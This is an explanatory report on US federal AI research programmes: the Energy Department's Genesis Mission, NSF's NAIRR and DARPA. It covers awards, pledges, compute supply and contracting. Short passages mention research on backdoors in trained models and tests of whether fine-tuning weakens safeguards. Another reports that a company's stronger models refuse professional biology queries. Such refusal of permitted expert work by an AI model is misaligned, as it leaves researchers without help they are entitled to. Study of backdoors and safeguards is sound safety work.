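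The competition also did not require lead researchers to be US citizens, so a foreign scientist at an American university could run a project even if ineligible for a federal job. Congress may make this harder. In July the House passed a defence bill that would bar certain foreign nationals from the non-public areas of every Energy Department laboratory, according to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). The Senate had not yet considered it.

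### Prometheus, the largest project

The largest award went to Prometheus, which Idaho National Laboratory (INL) leads. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* reports that the project aims to halve both reactor development time and operating costs.

Prometheus began before the funding call, and INL describes it as one of the pilot teams under the AI models consortium. In February 2026, about a month before the call opened, the laboratory announced a partnership with Nvidia that had the same two targets, according to ANS's *INL teams with Nvidia in Prometheus project to accelerate nuclear deployment* (2026). The call allowed teams that had already met the Phase I goals to apply directly for Phase II, and on July 22 the department selected Prometheus for $60 million over three years. That is four times the normal maximum, although the rules allowed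 exceptions.

The laboratory contributes its simulation programs. MOOSE is a general framework for simulating several physical processes together. BISON uses it to model nuclear fuel, Griffin to model the reactions in the core, and Pronghorn to model the flow of coolant. According to INL, Nvidia's work includes making these programs run faster on its GPUs. Speed matters because an AI model must be trained on the results of many runs before it can approximate a simulation. Engineers can then use the AI model to search quickly through possible designs and check the promising ones with the full simulation.

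X-energy, a reactor developer, is contributing $10 million and its designs for the Xe-100 reactor and TRISO-X fuel. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the designs will be the project's main technical platform. Without a real design to work on, the laboratories might produce tools that work only for idealized reactors.

The university partners are North Carolina State, Penn State, the University of Tennessee, Knoxville and the University of Texas at Austin. All four teach nuclear engineering, so they probably supply specialists and students who may later work for the laboratories or reactor companies. The other laboratories involved are Argonne, Oak Ridge and Sandia. World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* reports 32 partners in total.

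The team has raised more than $200 million in cost share from industry and another $30 million in capital, according to INL. This is far more than the rules required. If companies received the full 20% of the $60 million and did only research, they would get $12 million and need to add $3 million. The $200 million includes non-cash contributions, so the laboratory cannot treat it as a budget to spend freely.

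Some of the companies have more than one interest in the outcome. Amazon's cloud company is a partner in the project, and Amazon has also invested in X-energy and secured an option to deploy more than five gigawatts of its Xe-100 reactors in the United States by 2039. Methods developed on X-energy's design will probably suit that design best, which gives X-energy and Amazon an advantage over TerraPower and Oklo, two other reactor developers in the partnership. The government could still get good tools from the project, but it will need its own nuclear engineers to check how well they work on other reactors.

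Three years is also too short to show that development times have halved. The project can show sooner whether the simulations run faster and whether the AI model's predictions agree with them.

### How the department chose

Wright said at a summit in Washington on July 22 that the department had received more than 5,000 applications, and he announced the first 278 selections (The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026)). The main deadline had been May 1, so reviewers had less than 12 weeks. Every application went first to one programme manager, who passed it to others in the department. The department called the merit review rigorous, but it must have been difficult to find enough qualified reviewers who had not worked with any of the applicants, particularly when so many of the country's AI researchers were applying.

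In October the department announced 12 Phase II awards and six more Phase I projects. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the year's total as 297, although 278 plus these 18 is 296.

These numbers appear to come from the same call, since officials said in July that they would announce its remaining Phase II awards in the autumn. Dividing 297 by 5,000 gives a success rate of about 6% per application. But the rules allowed each institution in a team to file its own application, though the department discouraged this from April. If many teams did so, fewer than 5,000 projects were competing and a team's chance of success was better than 6%. The rate per team could be 7% or 12%, and we can't determine it from the published totals.

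FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported that the July awards totaled $250 million. Without Prometheus, that leaves $190 million for 277 projects, or about $690,000 each, which fits the Phase I range. The October Phase II awards totaled $159 million, an average of about $13 million. Together, the two rounds come to more than $400 million, well over the $293 million in the call. The call probably counted only money from past and current budgets, while the three-year awards also include money for later years, which Congress has yet to provide.

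Companies were the largest group of participants in the July awards but led few of the projects, according to DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

| | Projects led | Separate institutions taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 168 | 142 |
| Energy Department laboratories | 87 | 16 |
| Companies | 19 | 157 |
| Nonprofits | 4 | 13 |
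| Others | – | 14 |
| Total | 278 | 342 |

The second column counts each institution once, however many teams it belongs to, so it doesn't show that companies were in more teams than anyone else. ORNL leads nine projects and contributes to 32 others. HPCwire reported that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory leads 16 and has joined 26 more. These two laboratories therefore hold 83 places in teams between them, while a small company may hold only one.

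Universities led 60% of the projects, which is a little surprising because the department presents the programme as a partnership between its laboratories and industry. The figure fits the evidence that most people who publish AI research are at universities.

### What the pledges are worth

The department announced the first large set of private pledges at the July summit. DOE's *U.S. Department of Energy Announces More Than $800 Million in Partner Commitments* (2026) lists computing credits, access to AI models, cloud services, scientific expertise, research partnerships and some direct funding. In October the White House announced $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits from 11 partners. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, according to FedScoop, which leaves $700 million from the other eight, including Anthropic and Google.

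| Announced | Amount | Source of the support | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $320 million | Energy Department | Awards, largely to national laboratories |
| March 2026 | $293 million | Energy Department | Competitive research funding |
| July 2026 | Over $800 million | Consortium members | Credits, model access, expertise and some cash |
| July 2026 | Over $5 billion | More than 15 federal agencies | Awards, funding, datasets and facilities |
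| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 11 partners | AI tools and computing credits |

Adding these amounts together would probably count some money twice. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) presents the federal $5 billion as a single sum, which probably includes the Energy Department's own awards. The October pledges may also include some from July. In addition, some of the money was not yet available. The Defense Department, for example, said it was on track to commit $200 million from its fiscal 2026 budget and $1.3 billion from fiscal 2027, which had not begun.

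A credit entitles a researcher to a certain amount of the donor's product. Its stated value usually depends on the donor's own prices, and can differ from both what the credit costs the donor and what it is worth to the recipient. Suppose a company charges $1 million for a block of model use that costs it $300,000 to provide. It can announce a $1 million gift while giving up much less, unless it could have sold the same capacity to someone else. A laboratory that would have bought only $100,000 of the service gains even less than the company gives up.

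Cash is also more flexible. In July, Google promised $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units of text that developers use to charge for their models. A laboratory cannot use tokens to pay a postdoctoral researcher, repair a microscope or buy a competitor's model, and credits may expire before a project ends.

Under the funding call, a company that counts equipment or services towards its share of a project's cost must follow its usual accounting methods and cannot claim more than fair market value. But fair market value would not show what a credit is worth to the laboratory. It would be more useful for the consortium to publish how many GPU hours and tokens each company promised, how many it delivered and how many of them were used by researchers.

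Credits can also be worth more than their price. When AI chips are scarce, even a laboratory with plenty of money may be unable to rent a large group of them quickly, so guaranteed access to Nvidia's machines could be more useful than cash.

### New supercomputers

The companies are also helping to provide supercomputers on the laboratories' own sites. Nvidia is working with Argonne on two, Solstice and Equinox. AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, is working with Oak Ridge on two others, Lux and Discovery.

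The department used to spend several years specifying and buying its largest machines. Wright described the new approach in May 2026 as "a different kind of government business partnership" that skips that process. He said the government would not design or build the biggest new machines itself, because companies were better at it.

In the Lux partnership, Oak Ridge leases the machine instead of buying it, operates it, and provides the data, space, power and cooling. Tourassi called this "a true co-investment model". The partners aimed to have Lux working by July 2026. A lease suits hardware that ages quickly, since the laboratory does not have to keep an old machine to justify the purchase price. But a supplier that keeps ownership has more bargaining power when the lease ends. A fast deal with one company also gives taxpayers less assurance about the price than an open competition would.

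Nobody has made clear who will get time on the machines. Researchers normally compete for time at the department's large open computing centres by submitting proposals for review. Nvidia's Ian Buck said the Argonne machines would be "there for all of the scientists", but he did not say how time would be divided among laboratory staff, university teams and companies. AMD and Nvidia may reasonably expect some use of systems they helped pay for. If they received half of the time, a machine would be much less useful to public research than its size suggests.

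Researchers with Genesis awards are supposed to get computing through the platform. In April the department added the availability of computing to the factors it could consider when choosing projects, which suggests it did not expect to have enough for every good proposal.

### Did the mission take money from other research?

Some scientists fear that the mission is taking money from the rest of the Energy Department's research. The department's Office of Science is the country's largest funder of the physical sciences. In late 2025, Adrian Cho of *Science* reported worries that new offices for AI and fusion would be carved out of it. One longtime observer told him anonymously, "We can't abandon the rest of science."

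Granted AI, a company that serves grant applicants, makes the charge more strongly in a blog post, *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research*. It argues that the mission received no new appropriation, so every dollar for Genesis comes out of grants for research that scientists propose themselves. This is mostly right but too simple. IFP found that most of the funding came from the department's regular budget, including money for existing projects and for research that laboratories choose. Some came from the 2025 tax law.

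The concern has lasted through the mission's first year. AIP's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), a November interview with the mission's director, Under Secretary Darío Gil, covers the mission's achievements and worries about the rest of the department's science budget.

The budget figures support the charge only in part. Congress raised the Office of Science's budget to $8.4 billion for fiscal 2026, more than the administration had requested, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Congress Cuts Dept. of Energy Dollars, Shifts IIJA Funding*. Cho had put the budget at $8.2 billion, so it did not shrink overall. But the increase of about $200 million is only a third of the $614 million that the department offered for the platform and the first funding call. If the Office of Science had paid for everything in one year, it would have had to take about $400 million from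 other work. The actual amount, which nobody has published, is smaller because the office did not pay for everything and some of the money came from earlier budgets.

A scientist may also lose an ordinary grant but win a Genesis award. The October winners include an MIT project on the physics of fundamental particles, a Fermilab project on microchips for extreme environments, and a Berkeley project on running particle accelerators. Much of this is the kind of science the department has always funded. The clearest losers are researchers whose work would gain little from AI and those who could not find partners in the six weeks they had.

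The President's budget request for fiscal 2027 makes the concern more serious. It would end funding for atmospheric system research and cut funding for Earth and environmental systems modelling by 76%, with much of the remainder going to AI and the Genesis Mission, according to AIP. The division that funds advanced computing would lose only 1%. Liu (2026) noted in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that agencies leading the government's AI work also faced significant cuts. Congress did not follow the administration's request for 2026 and may not follow this one.

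A fair test of the charge would compare the number and size of ordinary grants in each field before and after the mission began, because a field such as atmospheric science could suffer large losses even if the total budget rose.

### Scientific results after one year

The mission moved quickly for a federal programme. The department had MOUs with 24 organisations less than a month after the order and selected its first 278 projects within eight months. Its announcements in that time were mostly about agreements, awards and pledges, and offer little evidence yet of faster discovery.

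The most tangible product was the platform, which lets researchers from different institutions sign in once to reach laboratory data, simulation tools and commercial AI models. To use a model, they select it and generate a key, with "no waiting on procurement", according to the department's recorded demonstration. The department showed the recording at the July summit after several delays, and it disappointed some of the audience.

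If the platform works as shown, it removes one of the main delays federal researchers face. A university chemist and a laboratory physicist on the same project could use the same commercial model without separate contracts. Tourassi said that single sign-on had been an administrative problem as well as a technical one. The demonstration does not show how many people use the platform, how often it fails or whether it has changed any scientific result.

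Most of the projects have not had time to produce findings. Phase I teams prepared budgets that began on July 1, 2026. The department will wait at least six months into each project before deciding whether the project can compete for Phase II, so the first decisions should come in January 2027 at the earliest. Teams can ask for three more months.

These decisions should provide the first systematic evidence. Each Phase I team must measure whether its method is on course to produce a major improvement in research. The share of teams that pass will be better evidence than the number that later receive Phase II money, because the department expects to fund only a small fraction. But the teams have a strong reason to report success, since projects without further funding will end. Outside reviewers will need to see the failed attempts and the comparison with ordinary methods as well as the best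 result.

The descriptions of the Phase II awards are about future work, although Gil said in October that the winners had "already demonstrated what is possible" with AI. The company Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital twin, or detailed simulation, of its SPARC fusion device. Operators can use it to plan how to run the real machine. The University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold and use it to train models. Both projects could be valuable, and it will be possible to tell whether each team delivered.

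It will be much harder to tell whether American science has become twice as productive. A count of papers would be a poor measure, because AI also makes papers easier to write. A better measure would be the time needed to reach a fixed goal, such as a material with certain properties. But each field would need its own goals and a record of how long the work used to take.

### Data, inventions and dependence on suppliers

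The funding call uses other transaction agreements, so the Bayh-Dole rules on who owns inventions do not automatically apply. Granted AI's *DOE Launches $293 Million Genesis Mission to Fund AI-Powered Research* reports that the agreements require domestic manufacturing. The partners can negotiate much of the rest. The official listing for the call, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), shows a revised sample agreement dated July 20, two days before the department announced the winners. Some teams may therefore have applied before they knew the final terms.

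*The Genesis Mission and the Future of AI-Enabled Research*, by the British research institute BISI, warned that unclear rules on data and intellectual property could widen the gap between rich and poor institutions. A small college may accept whatever its partners propose, while a large company has lawyers who can negotiate an agreement for each project.

In Prometheus, a model trained on X-energy's private reactor designs may retain information about them even after the team removes the original files. X-energy will want to keep such a model away from competitors, but the public has paid $60 million partly so that other reactor developers can benefit. The partners could publish the general method and keep the trained model private. They would need to agree on this before training begins, because their contributions are hard to separate afterwards. Phase II teams had to include a plan for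 managing and sharing data in their applications, while Phase I teams did not have to supply one until they received their awards.

Dependence on suppliers was already a problem in the mission's first months. Anthropic signed an MOU in December, but in March 2026 FedScoop found it missing from the mission's list of partners while the department reviewed its contracts. By October the company was among the donors again. Because the platform offers several models, such an exclusion should be less disruptive if teams test their work on more than one.

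Hardware is harder to change. Nvidia supplies chips for the Argonne machines, has pledged $1 billion to the consortium, and is adapting INL's reactor programs to its own GPUs. Oak Ridge, a partner in the same project, uses AMD chips in its new machines. Programs tuned for one company's chips often need more work before they run well on another's. The department seems to have anticipated this, since it said in December that anything produced for the mission would be "architecture-agnostic", meaning it would not depend on one kind of chip. Keeping that promise will take extra work by laboratory programmers, which a supplier has little reason to fund.

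In August 2026 the department also launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, according to DOE's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), a web page it keeps up to date. In *News from the Department of Energy*, DOE says it wants to release models with public weights as shared infrastructure for science. Such models would make the laboratories less dependent on commercial suppliers. Laboratory staff who help train them would also get practice in choosing data, running large training jobs and fixing problems.

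## The National AI Research Resource: computing and models for university researchers

The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers free supercomputer time, credits for commercial AI models and help using both. Researchers stay at their own institutions and choose their own questions, whereas universities that join the Genesis Mission work with national laboratories and companies on the Energy Department's priorities.

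### A $2.6 billion plan and a smaller programme

Congress ordered a plan for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in 2020, and the NAIRR Task Force, a group of 12 experts from universities, government and private organisations, delivered it in January 2023. The task force worried that only rich companies and universities could afford the computing and data that much AI research needed. *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) proposed that several agencies pay for computers, data and software at many sites, and that an independent operator connect them through one website. Most users would work in an open zone, while a secure zone would hold legally protected data.

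The task force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion was for the resources, in three rounds of $750 million, two years apart. Each round would buy equipment meant to last six years, so that some of it was always new. The operator would receive $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluators another $5 million. The task force wanted NAIRR both to serve many users and to let some of them train very demanding models, although chips in use for one purpose would be unavailable for the other.

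NSF started a much cheaper pilot in January 2024, using existing federal machines and gifts from companies. Fourteen other agencies took part, and by September 2025 the pilot had 28 private partners. Congress had still not authorised a full-scale version by then, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is now making it a permanent part of its research infrastructure (GovExec, 2026).

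In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR Operations Center. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The operations center's duties include building a single national website, coordinating the organisations that supply resources, and training users, according to *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026).

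The award averages $7 million a year, about an eighth of the lowest figure the task force gave for the operator. It includes no sum comparable to the $2.25 billion for resources. Under NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the center cannot spend the award on the computers that researchers use or on competitions to choose new ones. NSF will review the center's performance after two years. The award gives NAIRR a longer-term office, but its computing still depends on other federal budgets and on donors.

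### Applying for an allocation

Researchers and teachers at US universities and nonprofits can apply to use NAIRR, as can some companies. Everyone on a project must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, but most resources are open to noncitizens. A foreign professor who could not take a job at CAISI can therefore use NAIRR.

Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, describe the process for a full research project:

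1. The researcher submits a proposal of up to three pages that sets out the goal, calculates the computing it needs and shows that the team is ready to start.
2. At least two reviewers read it, in roughly monthly rounds. They consider whether the method is feasible, whether the team has the right experience, whether the project needs NAIRR and whether it fits NAIRR's priorities. These include AI for scientific discovery and research on interpretability, security and trust.
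3. A committee with a representative from every resource provider matches the successful projects to machines or services. It can change the amount or offer a different resource.
4. The researcher gets an answer within three months and access one to three weeks later. The team then has 12 months to use the allocation and must share its results openly.

A start-up request covers one resource for up to three months and gets a quicker answer, within two weeks. Teachers can also request computing for a course.

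Awards vary widely, but the sample requests in the guidance give some idea of their size. One team asks for 50,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour) and 25,000 hours on another kind of AI chip for about 200 training runs. Another asks for $16,000 of credit for OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer questions from visitors to a scientific data website. Michael and Middelkoop call both examples excellent and tell applicants to show their calculations. However, at the prices given in the second example, the total should be $16,500.

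Awards of Nvidia's cloud service are similar in size. They provide at least four of the company's DGX servers for at least a month, according to AInauten's *NAIRR Science Program Reshapes Scientific Research, Powered by NVIDIA AI Infrastructure*. Each server has eight GPUs, so the minimum award is about 23,000 GPU-hours.

For most professors, 50,000 GPU-hours is a lot. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Four GPUs would have to run continuously for 17 months to provide 50,000 GPU-hours.

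### What companies contribute

Companies give computing, software, datasets and API access to closed models, according to *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot* (Antypas, 2024). Anthropic and OpenAI supply models, and Microsoft and IBM supply cloud computing. The cloud company Voltage Park promised a million hours on Nvidia H100 GPUs, according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*. That would cover 20 requests of 50,000 hours each.

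Gifts can also stop. The September 2025 guidance listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause", and *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) still listed them as paused four months later. A gift may also cost the government money. NSF gave the San Diego center a grant to help researchers set up and run their work on Nvidia's cloud (UC San Diego, *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research*).

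### Use, demand and supply

The pilot served about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years. Antypas (2025), in *Overview of NSF’s Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, counted 350 approved projects after 15 months, which leaves roughly 550 for the next 15, so the pace seems to have increased.

She also counted more than 600 requests, so NSF had approved over half of them, even though some were probably still under review. NSF funded 19% of grant proposals in fiscal 2025, according to Allen and Taufer. But NAIRR's approval rate may understate demand, because applicants choose from a list of available resources, and the committee can approve a request while granting less than the applicant asked for. Researchers who need much more than the list offers, such as 10,000 GPUs for three months, have no reason to apply.

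NAIRR has a small supply of modern chips. In January 2026 its federally supported machines had 1,360 H100-generation GPUs. Running nonstop, these would provide about 11.9 million GPU-hours a year, enough for 238 projects at the sample request of 50,000 hours. NAIRR has been adding about 440 projects a year, and it shares some of these machines with other NSF users. Many projects must therefore request less time than the sample, or use older chips, donated cloud services or commercial models.

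NAIRR may not reach the institutions with the fewest resources. The pilot accepts applicants from institutions of any size, but from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the universities that do the most research made up about 71% of the users of NSF's shared national computers and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. A small college may have nobody with the skill or time to write the calculation that reviewers expect.

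### One allocation and one frontier model

An H100 can do just under 10^15 arithmetic operations a second at the precision that developers commonly use for training. Large training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that, or about 4 × 10^14. If all the GPU-hours in the sample request were on H100s, they would provide

50,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 operations per second ≈ 7.2 × 10^22 operations.

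The largest training run with a published estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. Dividing one by the other gives

(5 × 10^26) ÷ (7.2 × 10^22) ≈ 7,000.

It would therefore take about 7,000 such allocations to match one training run from 2025. Developers have not published figures for the leading models of 2026. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses 1.3 × 10^27 operations for one of them, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. Matching that run would take about 18,000 allocations. That guess may be low, since Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year.

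Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100s, roughly half of it for research and training. That capacity could provide 50,000 GPU-hours in less than two minutes. NAIRR's 1,360 modern federal GPUs would need about 29 years to repeat the Grok 4 training run.

An allocation can still train a useful model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token of training text. A team that used all 7.2 × 10^22 operations on one run could therefore train a model with 3 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. That is far smaller than a frontier model, but large enough to study how language models learn or to build a good specialised one. For example, researchers at an AI institute for agriculture are using NAIRR to train a model on more than 134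 million captioned images to recognise insects, weeds and plant diseases, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*.

### Four levels of access to a model

Many researchers want to study an existing large model rather than train one, and what they can learn depends on how much of the model they can access.

| Level of access | What a researcher can do | Research it allows | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|---|
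| Chat or API | Send requests and read the answers | Measuring errors, bias and refusals; using the model as a research tool | NAIRR and company schemes |
| Fine-tuning through the developer | Have a copy retrained on chosen examples without seeing its weights | Adapting a model to a field; testing whether more training weakens its safeguards | Company credits, if they cover a fine-tuning service |
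| Open weights | Run, inspect and alter the model on any suitable machine | Studying its internal workings; repeating experiments exactly | Public downloads, with NAIRR's GPUs to run them |
| Internals of a closed model | Examine its weights, training data and earlier versions | Explaining why the most capable models behave as they do | Developers, to their own staff and chosen partners |

Chat and API access suit different kinds of research. A chat subscription is enough for a chemist who wants help with a literature review, but a researcher measuring how often a model gives dangerous advice needs an API. If the developer changes or retires the model behind the API, nobody can repeat the experiment.

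By fine-tuning a model, researchers can study how further training changes it, which they cannot do just by asking it questions. A researcher might train a copy on a few hundred harmless examples and check whether it still refuses harmful requests. However, the developer keeps the weights, so the researcher cannot look inside the model for the cause of any change in behaviour.

With open weights, a researcher can look for the cause directly. Size is often the obstacle, because the largest open models do not fit on four GPUs. Antypas describes the National Deep Inference Fabric, an NSF project meant to let scientists probe and alter the internals of trillion-parameter models on shared machines. This would solve the hardware problem, but researchers still could not examine the internals of a closed model unless its developer supplied the weights.

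No scheme for university researchers appears to go that far. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten routes by which researchers can get AI models or computing, including NAIRR. Nine provide seats, credits or computing time, and the tenth provides a mixture. A university team can therefore show that a leading commercial model fails at something, but usually has to look for the reason in a different, weaker model. Ordinary API access also does not let the team test models with their screening software switched off, as CAISI did with American models.

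### The companies' own schemes

Companies now offer AI tools to far more researchers than NAIRR reaches. In July 2026, OpenAI promised free access for 100,000 researchers through 2027, starting with 10,000 that summer, in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. The offer is part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside science, which also covers OpenAI's work on the Genesis Mission. Applicants must come from selected universities with high research activity, which excludes many of the small colleges that NAIRR accepts.

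In August Anthropic opened 10,000 free or discounted one-year seats to university and nonprofit laboratories. According to its *Expanding support for scientists*, the company also offers up to $50,000 in credits per project, about three times the GPT-4o request in NAIRR's guidance. Researchers in biology and chemistry may use only its Opus models, because its stronger Fable models block professional biology queries as too easy to misuse. The company is working with the government on a separate access route for these scientists.

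Researchers have little protection if a company withdraws its offer. Anthropic's *Team plan for scientists terms* allow the company to decide who is eligible "in its sole discretion" and to revoke the offer from anyone who does not qualify. Of the ten access routes in Lavinda's study, six had no stated duration and seven had no published measure of use or results. Two AI-assisted readings of the terms produced the same two counts.

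An award may also go unused. Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, led a research team that received a free workspace with 25 seats. The team's university required a review even of free AI tools, so Lavinda requested one and got an automatic ticket number. The request was still unanswered after 18 days and when Lavinda's paper on the case came out. This is a single case, reported by the researcher involved. Outsiders could tell whether it was unusual if providers published some of the measures Lavinda proposes, such as the share of awards that people use and the time to first use.

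### Does shared computing keep research independent?

Taufer and colleagues argue that nobody can evaluate large companies' models independently without access to advanced computing, and that the companies have little reason to give it to possible competitors. They add that markets neglect ideas that are hard to sell. NAIRR has supported research of this kind, including a University of Washington study of whether people can remove hidden "backdoors" from a trained model and a University of Utah study of whether compressed language models stay accurate and robust. A company might have done either study, but it could have kept a bad result to itself, whereas NAIRR's users have to share their results.

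A CAISI tester can read the Washington paper but cannot consult the researchers who wrote it as colleagues. Some students who learn on NAIRR may later work for an agency, although few new AI PhDs have done so to date.

NAIRR is too small to train frontier models, but most published research needs far less computing, and an extra 50,000 GPU-hours can expand a study from one model to twenty. Even the task force's full budget would not have closed the gap with frontier developers. Epoch AI's figures for the largest known AI data centre imply a cost of about $50,000 per H100 equivalent. At that price, $2.25 billion would buy 45,000 of them, which would need almost 11 months to repeat the Grok 4 training run, with none available to other researchers during that time.

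Dependence on donors is a more serious problem because it affects research that NAIRR could otherwise support well. The donor companies sit on the committee that matches projects to resources, and applicants can keep their proposals from them only by requesting only government-funded resources. A professor who wants OpenAI credits to look for faults in OpenAI's models may therefore have to show OpenAI the plan first. No evidence has emerged that a company has blocked such a project, but a researcher could easily choose a safer topic to avoid the risk.

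NSF could reduce this problem cheaply. A hundred requests the size of the GPT-4o example would cost $1.6 million at list prices, less than a quarter of what the Operations Center receives in a year. NSF could buy the credits with separate funds and keep the projects confidential until publication. The companies could still prohibit certain uses in their terms of service, so NSF would also need them to promise not to close the accounts of researchers who reported faults.

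Concentrating NAIRR's computing on fewer projects would make larger ones possible but leave less computing for the rest. Antypas concluded from the pilot's first year that the largest projects might need consortia. Vista, a machine at the Texas center with 608 of NAIRR's H100-class GPUs, could train a model of about 90 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens if it did nothing else for a year. NAIRR would then have to turn away about 107 projects of 50,000 GPU-hours each. However, the consortium that trained the model could publish the training data, the code and every intermediate version, which commercial developers seldom do, and hundreds of groups with a few GPUs each could study them for years.

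That would be a better use of Vista than training several large models that only their makers examine. It would be a poor use if the consortium tried to compete with commercial models, which would be well ahead by the time it finished. NSF may soon have to give up less to try it, because its Leadership-Class Computing Facility is due to open in fiscal 2027 with the largest supercomputer at any academic institution. The Texas center is building the facility for about $457 million.

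## DARPA: running research through outside teams

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has no laboratories of its own. An agency official chooses a problem and pays outside teams to solve it, whereas university researchers who use NAIRR choose their own questions. DARPA's fiscal 2026 budget is $4.322 billion, according to the agency, almost 290 times CAISI's funding for the year.

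### Programme managers

The Defense Department created DARPA in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) counted about 100 programme managers, who oversaw roughly $3 billion a year, or about $30 million each. Companies did 62% of the agency's research in fiscal 2020 and universities 18%. Most of the rest took place in federal laboratories, nonprofits and federally funded research and development centres.

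Programme managers come from companies, universities and government. According to DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?*, candidates apply with a proposal for a new programme. The agency appoints managers for two years and may extend the term to four. They must be US citizens and able to get a security clearance.

DARPA's programme managers have unusual freedom to create programmes, and they can choose teams without outside review. A manager at the National Science Foundation usually inherits a programme, sends proposals to a panel of reviewers and funds mainly the ones the panel ranks highest. Before work begins, the DARPA manager sets milestones, such as an error rate that a prototype must reach by a certain date. If a team falls behind, the manager can end its project and move the money elsewhere with the agreement of the office head and DARPA's director. Most projects last three to five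 years.

Many DARPA projects fail. In 2011 an experimental hypersonic aircraft exploded nine minutes into a planned 30-minute flight, and DARPA ended the programme that year. In 2020 it closed a rocket-launching contest without a winner. The agency accepts such failures as part of ambitious research and limits its losses by funding each idea only long enough to find out whether it works.

About a quarter of the managers leave each year. In AI this turnover helps because recruits from companies and universities bring recent knowledge. But critics told the Congressional Research Service's sources that the agency loses track of what it has already tried and repeats it, and that managers tend to recruit their successors from the same circle of researchers. The system also depends heavily on the judgement of individual managers, who can back ideas that a review panel would reject but can also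 spend tens of millions of dollars badly before anyone objects.

### Hiring and contracting powers

DARPA needs special hiring rules to run this way. Since 1998 it has had the power to appoint technical experts for limited terms. The U.S. Code's *Personnel management authority to attract experts in science, engineering* now lets it fill up to 140 posts outside the civil service rules and pay up to 150% of the Vice President's compensation, well above the usual $253,100 cap on critical position pay.

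In the two years before the new power, DARPA took between 3.5 and 10 months to hire someone from outside government. According to Nextgov's *Meeting of the minds* (2000), its first 12 recruits under the scheme started an average of 34 days after receiving an offer. DARPA offered packages of $109,000 to $150,000 to these recruits, who had been earning $110,340 to $240,000 in industry. Some must have accepted large pay cuts, so speed and the chance to run a programme probably mattered as well as money. These figures come from DARPA's own report to Congress on a very small group.

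DARPA also relies on other transaction agreements. DARPA's Contracts Management Office explained in a June 2026 training course that the laws on competition, cost accounting and bid protests do not apply to these agreements, while those on fraud, civil rights and export controls do. The government's standard right to cancel a contract does not apply either, so DARPA's power to stop a failing project has to be written into the agreement, as do any payments that depend on milestones.

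According to the same training course, negotiating an agreement from scratch often takes longer than using a standard research contract, especially for inexperienced staff, and requires more work from the programme manager. The agreements also do not always bring in newcomers. GAO found that ten vendors received 57% of the Defense Department's spending through prototype and production agreements from fiscal 2021 to 2024. The ten included Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and several firms that manage groups of contractors and pass most of the money on to them.

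In JUMP 2.0, a five-year microelectronics programme, DARPA delegates the running of the research competition through a single agreement with SRC, an industry research body whose members include IBM, Micron and TSMC. SRC uses the competition to fund seven university-led centres, which involve 141 faculty researchers and 579 students at 42 universities. SRC's members pay half the cost, which doubles the funding DARPA provides, and the agreement gives DARPA access to a field where companies know more than the government does. But DARPA has one representative on a governing council that also includes several of the companies, so the research is likely to follow the companies' interests where these differ from the military's.

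### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA can also offer prizes, as it did in its largest recent test of AI, the AI Cyber Challenge. The challenge ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a newer federal health research agency. Teams had to build systems that could find and repair software flaws without human help. The targets were open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse, because hospitals, utilities and other vital services depend on them.

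Forty-two teams entered the competition. DARPA held the semifinal in August 2024 and gave the top seven teams $2 million each to continue (DARPA, 2024). The final took place a year later, with prizes of $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Prizes totaled $30.5 million, according to Woeste's *Hack to the Future*.

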